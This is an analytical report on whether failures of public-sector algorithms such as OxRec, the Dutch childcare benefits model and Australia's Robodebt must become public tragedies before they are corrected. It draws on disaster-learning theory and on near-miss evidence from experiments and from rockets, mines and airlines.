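# Whether AI Deployment Failures Must Become Public Tragedies Before Practice Changes

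## What counts as a failure, a correction and a public tragedy

Public bodies, hospitals and courts use algorithms to help decide whom to investigate for fraud, whom to test for a disease and whom to release from custody. Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) traced 40 campaigns against harmful algorithms in *The Fall of an Algorithm*. They found that organisations dropped some of the algorithms within hours of discovering the harm, while others kept causing harm for years.

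In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly accused around 10,000 families of fraud and made them repay tens of thousands of euros, which led to bankruptcies, job losses and divorces, according to Reuters' *Dutch government could resign on Friday over childcare subsidies scandal* (2021). An algorithm had helped pick the targets. The cabinet resigned over the affair on 15 January 2021.

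The Dutch probation service uses a tool called OxRec to estimate whether a suspect or offender will commit another crime. The tool contained coding errors from its introduction in 2018, and the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* estimates that correct use would have put about 21% of cases in a different risk category. The probation service paused OxRec on 12 February 2026 because of that inspection, although there was no known victim.

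Must people visibly suffer before an organisation fixes a harmful algorithm, or can an inspector, a test or a complaint prompt a fix sooner? The answer depends a good deal on what counts as a failure, a correction and a tragedy, and people use all three terms loosely.

### How a score becomes a decision

A risk score is a number estimating how likely a person is to commit fraud, fall ill or reoffend. To use OxRec, a probation officer enters thirteen facts about a person, such as age, sex and substance abuse. A formula turns these into a probability of reoffending within two years, which is classed as low, medium or high. The officer compares this category with their own judgement and either adopts it or gives reasons for departing from it. The advice then goes to the prosecutor or the court, and a judge decides.

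Fraud detection and medical screening work in much the same way, except that a score above some cut-off usually produces a flag, and an investigator then opens a file or a doctor orders another test. A lower cut-off catches more of the people the tool is meant to find, but it also flags more people who have not committed fraud or do not have the disease (false positives).

When fraud is rare, a tool that detects it can flag more honest people than fraudsters. Suppose 1% of 10,000 benefit claimants commit fraud, and a tool catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 5% of honest claimants. It would flag 80 of the 100 fraudsters and 495 of the 9,900 honest claimants. Only about 14% of the 575 people on the investigators' list would have committed fraud, yet the agency could truthfully advertise that its tool catches 80% of fraudsters and clears 95% of honest people.

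The same tool's flags are much more likely to be right where fraud is common. If 10% of the claimants cheated, it would produce 800 correct flags and 450 false ones, so nearly two flags in three would be right. A tool that worked well in one population can therefore do badly in another, or in the same population ten years later. Revalidation, a repeated check of a deployed tool's accuracy and coding against fresh data, is meant to catch this drift. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid found that the probation service had no consistent policy for revalidation.

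The harm done by the 495 false flags depends on what happens next. Most of the people flagged lose an hour if an investigator telephones them to check the facts, but they lose their income if the agency stops payments because of the flag. *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of the Dutch House of Representatives' committee of inquiry into fraud policy, concluded that flawed laws had erased the distinction between fraud and mistakes, so officials treated people who had made small errors as fraudsters. An algorithm can do great damage in such a system even when it performs exactly as its designers intended.

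Wrong scores are also hard to notice in individual cases. If OxRec gives a man a 20% chance of reoffending and he reoffends, the score was not necessarily wrong, since one in five such people would be expected to. The error shows only across a group. If 10 of 100 people with a score of 20% reoffend, rather than about 20, the tool overstates the risk. To find this out, someone has to wait two years, collect the outcomes and compare them with the scores. Probation officers often never learn whether the people they assessed reoffended, so the staff closest to the tool had little chance of spotting the fault by experience. They lacked a feedback channel, meaning any route by which evidence of a fault reaches someone able to correct it.

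### Failure, near miss, correction and redress

A deployment failure is harm, or a serious error likely to cause harm, from an algorithm already in use on real people. OxRec qualifies as a serious error likely to cause harm, although nobody can identify a person it hurt. A system that its designers abandon during design does not qualify. Johnson and colleagues include such systems in their 40 cases, which makes sense for a study of why organisations abandon algorithms but less sense for a study of how long people stay exposed to a fault.

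A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses "incident" for both near misses and harmful events, and notes that no agreed definition of an AI incident existed as of July 2025. It distinguishes incidents from hazards, which are the conditions in a system that make an incident possible. Suppose a programmer mixes up two date formats in a fraud tool. The mix-up is a hazard until someone runs the code. If the tool then produces a list of 300 wrongly flagged claimants and a clerk throws it away because it looks odd, that is a near miss. If the clerk does not notice the problem, and letters go out and payments stop, that is a harmful event.

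The owner is the organisation with the power to change or stop the system, which is often not the one that invented it. Researchers at Oxford University developed OxRec, but three Dutch probation organisations ran it, and the coding errors were in their software.

A correction is a change that ends the faulty behaviour, whether the owner repairs the system or stops using it. Apologies and promises to review do not count. Johnson and colleagues separate repair from abandonment and study only abandonment, partly because some critics hold that certain systems, such as predictive policing, are beyond repair. Both count when measuring delay, since either one ends people's exposure to the fault. A quiet correction is one made before any public scandal about the system. The probation service quietly corrected one of OxRec's faults. The formulas for detained and non-detained people had been swapped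 since 2018, and the service fixed them in autumn 2025, months before the inspectors' findings came out, according to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026).

Redress means reversing past decisions or compensating the people harmed, and it follows a separate timeline from correction. By the end of 2025 the Dutch authorities had recognised 43,753 parents as victims of the benefits scandal, each entitled to at least €30,000, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) confirms that the target for completing financial compensation is the end of 2027, almost seven years after the cabinet fell. If redress counted as part of correction, that failure would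 still be uncorrected today. OxRec presents a different difficulty, because the tool is off but nobody knows whom to compensate.

### Publicity without a tragedy

Publicity is the public release of a finding about a system, whether or not anyone is known to have been seriously harmed. A public tragedy requires serious harm to identifiable people that becomes widely known and puts political or legal pressure on the system's owner.

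OxRec shows why failure, correction and public tragedy should be kept separate, though many accounts of algorithmic scandals conflate them. The inspectors' findings made the news, and members of parliament asked the government about them. The title of one set of replies, *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het artikel Kans op herhaling criminelen jarenlang verkeerd berekend* (2026), includes a headline reporting that the probation service had miscalculated criminals' chance of reoffending for years. One member asked how many violent offenders had been released early because of the errors. The state secretary could not give a number. Van Bruggen (2026), in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het gebruik van foutieve algoritmes bij de reclassering*, explained that nobody can establish whether officers would have given different advice, let alone whether courts would have decided differently, because each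 piece of advice rested on a human judgement that cannot be reconstructed.

The case received a lot of publicity, but there was no tragedy. Classifying it as a "scandal" would attribute the result to public suffering, when an inspectorate achieved it.

Publicity can also come and go without effect. Van Nispen and Dekker (2020), in *Vragen van het lid Van Nispen (SP) aan de Minister voor Rechtsbescherming*, discussed a newspaper report that OxRec might lead to ethnic profiling, and the tool stayed in use for more than five years after that. (The newspaper's complaint concerned discrimination and not the coding errors, which nobody had yet found.)

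The definition of a public tragedy includes pressure on the owner. This does not guarantee that a tragedy brings change, as long as we treat pressure and correction separately. A minister can face a furious parliament and leave the system running. If a newspaper names a victim but no politician, regulator or court reacts, the case counts as publicity about harm rather than a public tragedy, though some readers will find that harsh.

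### Measuring the delay

Three intervals describe how long a fault lasts. An invented city and its fraud score will show how they fit together.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2015 | The city starts scoring benefit claimants |
| 1 September 2017 | A caseworker writes a memo: the score keeps flagging honest people with irregular wages |
| 1 March 2021 | A national newspaper tells the story of a family who lost their home after a false flag, and councillors demand answers |
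| 1 June 2021 | The city switches the score off |
| 1 June 2024 | The city finishes compensating the families |

The time to first warning runs from deployment to the first documented sign of the fault, here 30 months. The time from warning to correction runs from that sign to the repair or stop, here 45 months. The time from exposure to correction runs from wide public knowledge of the fault to the repair or stop, here three months, which are included in the 45. None of these periods includes the three years of compensation.

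The mayor in this story can truthfully say that the city acted within three months, and the caseworker that it took almost four years. Johnson and colleagues start their timelines at the system's release, which is sensible when the records are thin. But a total counted from release (75 months for the invented city) combines the time before anyone knew about the failure with the time when somebody knew and nothing happened. Better testing would shorten the first period, while shortening the second requires someone with the power or the incentive to act.

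If the city had instead acted on the memo by 1 December 2017, the time from warning to correction would have been three months. There would have been no time from exposure to correction, because there would have been no exposure. Quiet corrections and scandals can therefore be compared only by the time from warning to correction.

The delay between the first warning and the correction will tend to look longer for scandals, partly because people search harder for the first warning. After a scandal, a parliamentary inquiry may search the archives and find a forgotten memo from years earlier, whereas nobody does this after a quiet repair.

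### Necessary, sufficient or merely faster

"Tragedy drives change" can mean at least three things, and the evidence that would settle one of them may be irrelevant to another.

In its strict form, the thesis means that owners do not correct serious faults until a public tragedy happens. OxRec is a well-documented counterexample, which is enough to refute that version. A looser version remains open, in which quiet corrections happen but are rare, or happen only where the repair is cheap and no politician has a stake in the system. Quiet corrections of expensive, politically prized systems would be strong evidence against the looser version, while a long search that found only trivial corrections would support it.

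Tragedy may still be necessary even if it happens at another agency. The inspectors who examined OxRec wrote that they supervise algorithms because the effects can be severe, and the benefits scandal was one of their two examples. Perhaps the probation service needed no tragedy of its own because another agency had already had one. In that case tragedy is still necessary, unless some fields introduced checks such as auditors, trial periods and scheduled revalidation before any disaster.

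Sufficiency is the claim that once a tragedy occurs, the owner corrects the fault. Any system that kept running after a public tragedy would count against it. A wider form of the claim is that the tragedy also changes how the owner treats its other systems. The Dutch record on this is discouraging. Three years after the cabinet fell, the House of Representatives' committee of inquiry concluded that the underlying patterns were "still in place" and that more scandals could follow. The Dutch benefits agency still uses an algorithm in which the national Court of Audit found serious defects in May 2025, according to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026). This case differs from the old scandal because the algorithm finds parents who may need help to avoid debts, and more than 1,800 had accepted help by June 2024. But the auditors worried that fraud investigators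 could read what parents had told their advisers in confidence, and the earlier scandal gave the agency especially strong reason to act quickly on such a warning.

The most modest reading is that tragedy is neither necessary for change nor certain to bring it, but shortens the wait. The invented city seems to fit this reading, since it did nothing for 42 months after the memo, then stopped using the system within three months of the newspaper story. But a before-and-after comparison within one case proves little, because a court ruling or a replacement system might have been coming anyway. Better evidence would compare similar faults with and without a tragedy and measure the time from first warning to correction in each. Public records make this difficult because they miss many quiet corrections.

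The comparison is also distorted because the longer a faulty system runs, the more people it can hurt and the likelier a tragedy becomes. Cases with a tragedy will therefore show long delays even if the tragedy sped up the final step, so those delays don't show that tragedies fail to speed up correction. Evidence for that would be a group of owners who, once warned, moved no faster after a tragedy than comparable owners moved without one. OxRec gives a rough idea of the pace without a tragedy. The inspectors warned the probation service's managers in July 2025, and the pause came seven months later. Van Bruggen told parliament that preparing new working arrangements took that long and that an earlier pause would not have been responsible. It is unknown whether an earlier pause would still have seemed impossible if newspapers had named a victim.

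## Theory and experiments on learning from disasters and near misses

Sociologists, psychologists and political scientists have spent decades studying organisations that ignore warnings for years and then reform in a hurry once people die, the opposite of what happened with OxRec. Their explanations differ a good deal on how possible it is to correct problems without a disaster.

### Why warnings go unheeded

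In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland traced many reforms to "focusing events". These are sudden and fairly rare, they do harm or reveal that worse harm is possible, and the public learns of them at the same time as policymakers. Politicians have time for only a few problems, and a focusing event moves a problem up their agenda and strengthens the groups that already wanted action on it. The US Congress argued for more than a decade about who should pay for oil spills, then passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, the year after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska. But a disaster alone was not always enough. Birkland found that hurricanes changed policy less than earthquakes did, partly because an organised community of scientists and engineers had earthquake proposals ready.

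The sociologist Barry Turner used British inquiry reports to study the years before disasters. In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), he described an "incubation period" in which signs of danger pile up and nobody puts them together. In 1966, for example, a heap of coal waste slid onto a school at Aberfan in Wales and killed 144 people. Three years earlier, a council engineer had written to the National Coal Board about the danger of tipping waste behind that school. Turner thought people miss such signs because the signs clash with what everyone in the organisation believes about the hazard, and because insiders assume that outsiders who complain don't understand the work. The incubation period ends when the disaster makes the old belief impossible to hold.

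The sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) describes how experts can get used to a danger they know about. Engineers working on NASA's space shuttle knew that hot gas was eroding the rubber seals in its booster rockets, which the design did not allow for. Each time a shuttle returned safely, they took that flight's damage as evidence that the seals could tolerate it, and then accepted a little more. In January 1986 a seal failed and seven astronauts died. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. It can happen without bad intent, since the engineers believed throughout that they were following sound procedure.

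Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) is gloomier. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, summarise it as arguing that accidents are a normal property of systems whose parts interact in complex ways and are tightly coupled, meaning that one step follows another with little chance to intervene. In such systems, small failures combine in ways nobody expected. They think AI inside an organisation's workflow fits the description, because an output can pass quickly through automated steps into a decision that is hard to reverse. That seems right for a fraud flag that stops a payment automatically, but much less so for OxRec, where human judgement came between the score and the sentence.

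The last explanation is political. In "The Politics of Blame Avoidance" (1986), R. Kent Weaver argued that voters react more strongly to losses than to gains, so politicians work harder to avoid blame than to earn credit. A minister who inherits a faulty system has reason to keep it off the agenda, pass it to another body or find a scapegoat. Christopher Hood, in *The Blame Game* (2011), extended the idea to officials, who can arrange contracts and committees so that others take the blame. Popchanovska and colleagues add that denial after an AI incident not only protects a reputation but also delays the evidence that regulators and courts need before they can act, which can prolong people's exposure to the harm.

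### When stopping pays

A little arithmetic, much like the economist Gary Becker's 1968 treatment of crime, shows how these explanations fit together. An owner that counts only its own costs will correct a fault when

p × P + h > C

Here p is the chance that the fault becomes public in the coming year, and P is the penalty if it does, in fines, dismissals or lost elections. The harm the owner expects whether or not it becomes public, such as lost appeals and wasted investigations, is h. C is the one-off cost of stopping.

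The invented city with the fraud score might put the chance of exposure in the next year at 5% and the resulting penalty at €10 million. It loses €300,000 a year on pointless investigations, and abandoning the score would cost €2 million. Continuing for a year has an expected cost of €800,000, so the city continues.

| What changes | Expected cost of continuing for a year | Cost of stopping | Cheaper choice |
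|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% × €10m + €0.3m = €0.8m | €2m | Continue |
| A public tragedy makes exposure certain | 100% × €10m + €0.3m = €10.3m | €2m | Stop |
| A published yearly audit raises the chance of exposure to 20% | 20% × €10m + €0.3m = €2.3m | €2m | Stop |
| A court makes the city repay wrongly stopped benefits, which raises its own costs to €1.6m a year | 5% × €10m + €1.6m = €2.1m | €2m | Stop |
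| Staff keep a tested manual procedure ready | 5% × €10m + €0.3m = €0.8m | €0.7m | Stop |

A tragedy changes the calculation more than anything else in the table, but a chance of exposure of just over 17% would have been enough to make the city stop. The other changes would also make it stop, with far less suffering. If the false flags cost families €6 million a year, the calculation leaves that out unless a court or a law makes the city count it.

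The time horizon also matters. If the yearly costs simply add up, an owner that looked three years ahead would compare €2.4 million in costs with the €2 million and stop without outside pressure. A politician who expects to change jobs next year has little reason to look that far ahead.

Blame makes things worse, because stopping a system invites people to ask why. Suppose there is a 30% chance that those questions lead to the same €10 million penalty. The expected cost of stopping then rises from €2 million to €5 million, and only the tragedy, not the yearly audit, is still enough to justify it. One remedy is to promise leniency to people who admit their mistakes, which is part of the thinking behind aviation's confidential reporting system.

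Birkland's focusing event suddenly makes it worse for an owner to carry on as before, and Weaver and Hood explain why admitting a fault is so damaging. All of this assumes the owner knows the numbers. Turner and Vaughan describe people who greatly underestimate the danger, and Perrow doubts that anyone can estimate it well in a complex system. If people usually misjudge the danger, better incentives will do less than the table suggests. Experiments can test this directly by giving people a lucky escape and then seeing how they estimate the risk.

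### Near misses in the laboratory

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose mission, depending on the version, succeeded, avoided failure only by luck, or failed. Participants rated the lucky manager and the successful one similarly, but their ratings of the manager whose mission failed differed significantly from both. They judged the outcome rather than the decision, so their ratings gave the lucky manager no reason to change.

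Dillon and Tinsley's next experiments concerned people's own choices. In one, according to a supplement, everyone saw the same data on past failures, but only one group read a final paragraph about near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often, even though it had more evidence of danger.

Some reassurance after a near miss is reasonable. Suppose an engineer thinks a part has either a 10% or a 40% chance of failing each time it is used, and considers the two equally likely, so her best estimate is 25%. If the part survives one use, she can apply Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence) to put 60% on the lower figure, which reduces her estimate to 22%. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether revisions like this explained their results, and concluded that people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. Someone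 can therefore state the correct risk and still act as though it had fallen, so a warning that only repeats the number may not help much.

Later experiments showed that some near misses do alarm people. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people underestimate the danger next time if they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, but take more precautions if they see it as a disaster that almost happened. Visible damage seems to make the second view more likely. In Dillon and Tinsley's *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (2015), participants facing a hurricane threat were less likely to protect themselves if they had heard about a harmless near miss in an earlier storm than if they had heard nothing about an earlier storm. A near miss with salient bad consequences did not have this effect.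 Participants' general appetite for risk stayed the same across the groups, but those who heard about the harmless near miss became more optimistic.

Algorithmic near misses will often reassure people, which weakens the hope that a small accident with advanced AI will serve as a warning. When a clerk throws away an odd-looking list of flagged claimants, managers can conclude that the human check works. They could equally conclude that a more tired clerk would have sent the claimants letters, but the first conclusion comes more easily because nothing visibly broke.

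*The day after the disaster* (Liang, Rakow and colleagues, 2022) compared near misses with direct losses. It pooled seven experiments in which 841 undergraduates chose a house in one of three villages on each of 400 rounds and earned points for it. One village was safe. In another, a disaster struck about once in 100 rounds and hit 90% of the houses. In the third, disasters struck about once in 10 rounds and hit 9% of the houses. A house in either risky village therefore had the same 0.9% chance of damage per round, and these figures stayed on the screen throughout.

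After players lost points to a disaster, the share moving house rose by 53 percentage points in the village with rare, large disasters and by 45 percentage points in the one with small, frequent disasters. When the disaster struck neighbours but spared the player, the increases were 14 and 8 percentage points. A disaster in a different village had no detectable effect.

The slight caution after a near miss need not contradict Dillon and Tinsley, because these players saw visible damage when their neighbours' houses turned black on the map. It is more troubling that, after a first disaster, 52% of players left the village with rare, large disasters but only 28% left the one with small, frequent ones, although the risk to each house was identical. Wrong fraud flags resemble the small disasters because they affect one household at a time.

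Players' alarm also wore off quickly. After a first disaster, 70% moved house on the next round, compared with 25% on the round after that. The 261 players who suffered at least three disasters must have gone back into danger each time. These were students playing for a bonus of about $2.50, so the exact percentages would not carry over to a ministry. The comparison between direct and witnessed losses is more worrying, because the players who moved had suffered the losses themselves. When a benefits agency wrongly cuts off a family, the family bears the loss and the agency, like the neighbour in the game, only witnesses it.

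### Rockets, coal mines and airlines

Organisations might do better than students because they have engineers, archives and investigators, and their failures cost money. Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai examined more than 4,600 orbital launches from nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, they modelled the chance that a launch would fail, given an organisation's past successes and failures. Organisations that had failed before were less likely to fail later than those that had not. A year on, organisations retained 89% of what they had learned from failures but only 34% of what they had learned from successes. If the loss continued at the same rate, after five years they would retain more than half of what they had learned from failures and almost nothing of what they had learned from successes.

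These organisations learned little from small failures and near misses. Madsen and Desai found that the size of a failure affected how well an organisation learned from it. In University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), Desai illustrated this with two shuttle flights. Insulation broke off during a launch of Atlantis in 2002 and damaged a booster rocket, but the mission went well and NASA did little to investigate. Much the same fault occurred when Columbia launched in January 2003, and NASA lost the shuttle and its crew of seven. Investigators then went through 30,000 documents, interviewed more than 200 people and recommended 29 changes. Vaughan had published her account of the Challenger seals six years before the Atlantis flight, which suggests that knowing about the normalisation of deviance doesn't protect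 an organisation from it.

Coal mining gives the clearest comparison between large and small accidents. Madsen (2009), in *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain*, studied US mines from 1983 to 2006. His data covered 20,864 mines and 938 fatal accidents, according to Brigham Young University, where he worked. A fatal accident cut the likelihood of another at the same mine by about 85% over the next two years. A minor accident cut the likelihood of a fatal one by 7%, for only a year. The effect of a fatal accident also disappeared after about five years. Madsen suspected that mines forgot because of staff turnover, which was 37% a year, but his data could not establish why mines learn or forget.

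A fatal accident also reduced the likelihood of one at any other US mine, but only by 2.5 to 3%. A typical mine has a fatal accident about once in 250 years, so even an 85% reduction at a single mine prevents very few. The whole industry had about 39 fatal accidents a year, and 3% of those is roughly one a year. Taken at face value, these figures imply that the small reduction in risk across thousands of other mines saved far more lives than the large reduction at the mine where the accident happened. This matters for algorithms because most agencies will never have a benefits scandal of their own. A modest response from all of them to one agency's scandal could matter more than thorough reform at that agency.

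The effect on other mines grew stronger after three or four years, probably because regulation tightened, and then faded. That timing fits Birkland's account, since miners hear about a death within days but legislatures and inspectorates need years to make new rules in response.

Airlines are the most encouraging case. Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, followed 310 US airlines from 1983 to 1997. They counted 1,346 accidents, which involve death, serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft, and incidents, which affect or could affect safety without going that far. Airlines with more of these events in the previous three years had somewhat lower rates afterwards. But the variety of causes mattered more than the number of events. Haunschild and Sullivan sorted causes into 23 categories and measured variety as

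H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of causes in category i. An airline whose events all have one cause scores 0, and one with four equally common causes scores about 1.39. A typical (one standard deviation) increase in variety across an airline's recent events went with about 1.7 fewer accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, against an average of about four.

An airline executive told Haunschild and Sullivan how an airline can learn from different kinds of errors. One of the airline's pilots took off without de-icing the plane, and a maintenance crew forgot to replace covers on the engines. After either event alone, the airline might have blamed somebody and moved on. Because both happened, it looked further and found that pressure for on-time departures was behind both. Haunschild and Sullivan also found that airlines with more varied experience later had fewer pilot errors.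 They could not tell whether the airlines had stopped blaming pilots or the pilots themselves had learned.

Two of their results are evidence against the idea that organisations learn only from disasters. When they analysed incidents alone, airlines with more varied past incidents still tended to have fewer later ones, so airlines appear to learn from events in which nobody died. Across the whole sample, airlines whose past events were more severe had higher rates of later events, which doesn't support the view that organisations learn more from bigger shocks. However, this pattern may only reflect badly run airlines having worse accidents, and it was reversed among airlines with uniform fleets.

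The evidence that firms learn from other firms' failures is weaker for airlines than for mining. Airlines with varied fleets improved as the whole industry flew more miles. They may have learned from other airlines' accidents, but better aircraft and stricter regulators would produce the same pattern.

*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) examined how airlines learn from near misses. According to The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016), airlines improved after their own accidents and those of other airlines, but near misses led to changes only where the danger was obvious. Madsen believed that airlines pay more attention to near misses than any other industry does. If so, other industries probably do no better at learning from near misses that look harmless.

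### Which theories rule out learning without disaster

None of the theories considered here implies that practice changes only after a disaster, though Perrow's comes closest. He held that some systems will have accidents whatever their managers do, and that attempts to prevent accidents can even do harm. High reliability theorists believe that organisations with the right characteristics can prevent accidents. *Learning from Incidents* (Cooke, 2003) takes a position between the two. It argues that small incidents are inevitable in a complex system, so an organisation should collect as many reports of them as it can and use them to make disasters rarer and less severe. The airline results favour Cooke's position over the most pessimistic reading of Perrow. Perrow's theory also concerns whether accidents happen, and does not imply that an owner who finds a coding error will refuse to fix it.

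Turner and Vaughan both worked backwards from disasters, a method that finds the warnings people ignored but misses the ones they heeded. Their work can therefore explain a long delay, but it doesn't show that long delays are typical. It also implies that if insiders have grown used to a problem, more review by the same insiders should achieve little, and someone with different habits is more likely to catch it. OxRec fits this prediction fairly well because outside inspectors forced action, although the probation service fixed one fault itself.

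Birkland's argument covers problems that must reach the political agenda to be solved. Passing a new law requires this, but correcting a formula usually does not, so his argument allows for an office quietly repairing its own software. Weaver and Hood also allow for change without tragedy, and in one respect they challenge the tragedy thesis more than anyone else. If officials mainly want to avoid blame, they may respond to a scandal by sacking a manager and leaving the system unchanged. Weaver and Hood would expect officials to correct a system quietly when stopping is easy and nobody loses face, and to resist when a minister has boasted about the savings.

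Fading attention and departing staff explain the mining figures better than penalties alone. The 85% effect was gone within about five years, but if only penalties drove behaviour, mines should stay careful for as long as the penalties last. A check that recurs on a fixed date might therefore outlast the lesson of a disaster, because it does not depend on anyone remembering why it began.

All these results from rockets, mines and aircraft are probably too optimistic when applied to algorithms. A failed launch is hard to conceal, and the organisation loses its own rocket. But when an agency wrongly accuses a claimant of fraud, the claimant bears most of the loss, and the agency may record the repayment as money saved.

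## Welfare fraud systems stopped after a public scandal

Welfare agencies in the Netherlands, Australia and the US state of Michigan all ran automated checks that wrongly treated large numbers of people as debtors or fraudsters. The dates don't fully support the standard use of these cases as examples of reform by scandal. The Dutch cabinet fell after the worst faults had ended, Australia's scheme continued through almost three years of public anger, and Michigan switched off its automatic fraud findings before most of the publicity.

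### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents can claim a state contribution to day care costs that covers up to 90% of the bill for low-income households, as Gilman explains in *Code and Consequences* (2026). The tax authority paid this money in advance and checked afterwards. Until October 2019, it held that parents who could not prove they had paid their whole share of the bill were entitled to no benefit for that year.

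Suppose a family has a bill of €12,000, of which the state pays €10,800 and the parents pay €1,200. If the parents can prove only €1,000 of their share, they would have to repay €180 under a proportional rule, which is 90% of the missing €200. Under the Dutch rule, they had to repay all €10,800. The authority also refused a normal repayment plan to parents it judged to have acted with intent or gross negligence.

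Parents came under suspicion in at least two ways. One was through the risk classification model, which the authority adopted in 2013. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), it gave each application a score between 0 and 1, and officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications without knowing why they had scored high. Non-Dutch nationality raised the score. Independently of the model, a special anti-fraud team investigated childminding agencies that it distrusted and stopped the benefits of the parents who used them. In 2014 it did this to about 300 families, all clients of one agency in Eindhoven.

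The treatment of those families prompted the clearest early warnings. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote in an internal memo that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate the families. Her managers did not follow her advice, and the public did not learn of the memo until late 2020. In August 2017 the national ombudsman published *Geen powerplay maar fair play*, a report on 232 of the families, which also recommended compensation, but the families did not get it.

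The newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws began covering the story in September 2018, and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking questions. In October 2019 the Council of State, the highest court for benefit disputes, abandoned the all-or-nothing reading of the law that it had upheld for years. The state secretary responsible resigned that December. In July 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and the tax authority stopped using the model the same year. Parliament published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), only after that, in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned four weeks later.

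The all-or-nothing rule therefore lasted 31 months after Palmen's memo and about 13 months after the press reports began. Publicity may well have influenced the judges, but the timing alone can't prove it. The cabinet's resignation, which is what most people remember, did not end the rule or the model.

Parliament's report led the government to promise €30,000 to each victim within a week, but the government still expects to be paying some of the more than 43,000 recognised parents in 2027. Palmen became the state secretary in charge of redress in December 2024.

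The law and its harsh application did most of the financial damage, while the model affected which families suffered it. Gilman attributes the vast majority of the accusations to administrative mistakes or discriminatory algorithmic targeting, but these are different faults. Even if an unbiased model had picked only parents with errors in their paperwork, those families would still have lost a year's benefit over a missing receipt. If the model had been just as biased but the penalties had been proportionate, foreign parents would still have faced discrimination through extra checks, but few would have faced ruin. Gilman cites an estimate that people of foreign descent were about 3.5 times as likely to come under suspicion of fraud.

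Palmen's memo went to the people whose decisions it criticised. The country's highest administrative court sided with them until 2019, so they could treat the memo as one lawyer's opinion. The parliamentary inquiry also criticised an assumption within the system that 80% of recipients were fraudsters. Officials who believe that will take anger from many parents as a sign that the checks are working, much as Turner described. The ombudsman could recommend compensation but not order it. Parliament had the power to intervene, but according to Gilman, officials misled it and hid how the system worked.

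### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme relied on simple arithmetic rather than a risk model. From 2015 the Department of Human Services compared the earnings that benefit recipients had reported each fortnight with the annual earnings held by the tax office. It had no fortnightly figures from the tax office, so it divided each annual total by 26. If the average was higher than the amount a person had reported, the department asked them to prove it wrong and demanded money back if they failed, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026).

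A hypothetical student earns A$2,000 a fortnight from work in the first half of the tax year, then studies in the second half on a benefit of A$550 a fortnight. She truthfully reports earning nothing while she studies. Under a simplified version of the real rules, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight.

| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights (working) | Last 13 fortnights (on benefit) |
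|---|---|---|
| True earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit received | None | A$550 |
| Benefit due, according to the average | Not checked | A$100 |
| Supposed overpayment | None | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights the invented debt comes to A$5,850, although she received exactly what the law allowed. Averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same amount all year, but people who claim benefits often don't. An expert who reported to the later royal commission pointed out on the website Austaxpolicy that students are especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year don't match. The checks reached back to 2010–11, so she might have to find payslips from a job she left years earlier.

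A departmental minute set out the idea for the scheme in June 2014. That November, before the scheme began, the Department of Social Services received legal advice that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. The proposal that ministers approved in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a manager at Human Services had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the proposal.

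According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, the pilot began in April 2015 and heavy public criticism came at the end of 2016. The department paused the scheme in January 2017 to deal with problems in the rollout, but it did not give up averaging. In February, The Saturday Paper reported that a young man had killed himself while debt collectors were pursuing him. A Senate committee opened an inquiry that month and in June recommended suspending the scheme.

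That was a public tragedy by any reasonable definition. It had an identified victim, wide coverage and pressure from parliament, yet the scheme continued for another 33 months. Robodebt is therefore a clear counterexample to the claim that a tragedy is enough to bring about correction. The delay was five years if counted from the legal advice of November 2014.

The ombudsman's investigation was the best early chance to stop the scheme. It began in January 2017 and depended on the scheme's owner for its most important evidence. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior Social Services official intentionally misled the ombudsman. According to the royal commission, officials falsely claimed that the 2014 advice concerned a different proposal, and they withheld the instructions to the lawyers, which would have shown that the claim was false. In April 2017 the ombudsman concluded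 that the scheme was operating consistently with the law, and the department resumed it. An investigation like this can be worse than none, because the owner can cite it in response to later critics.

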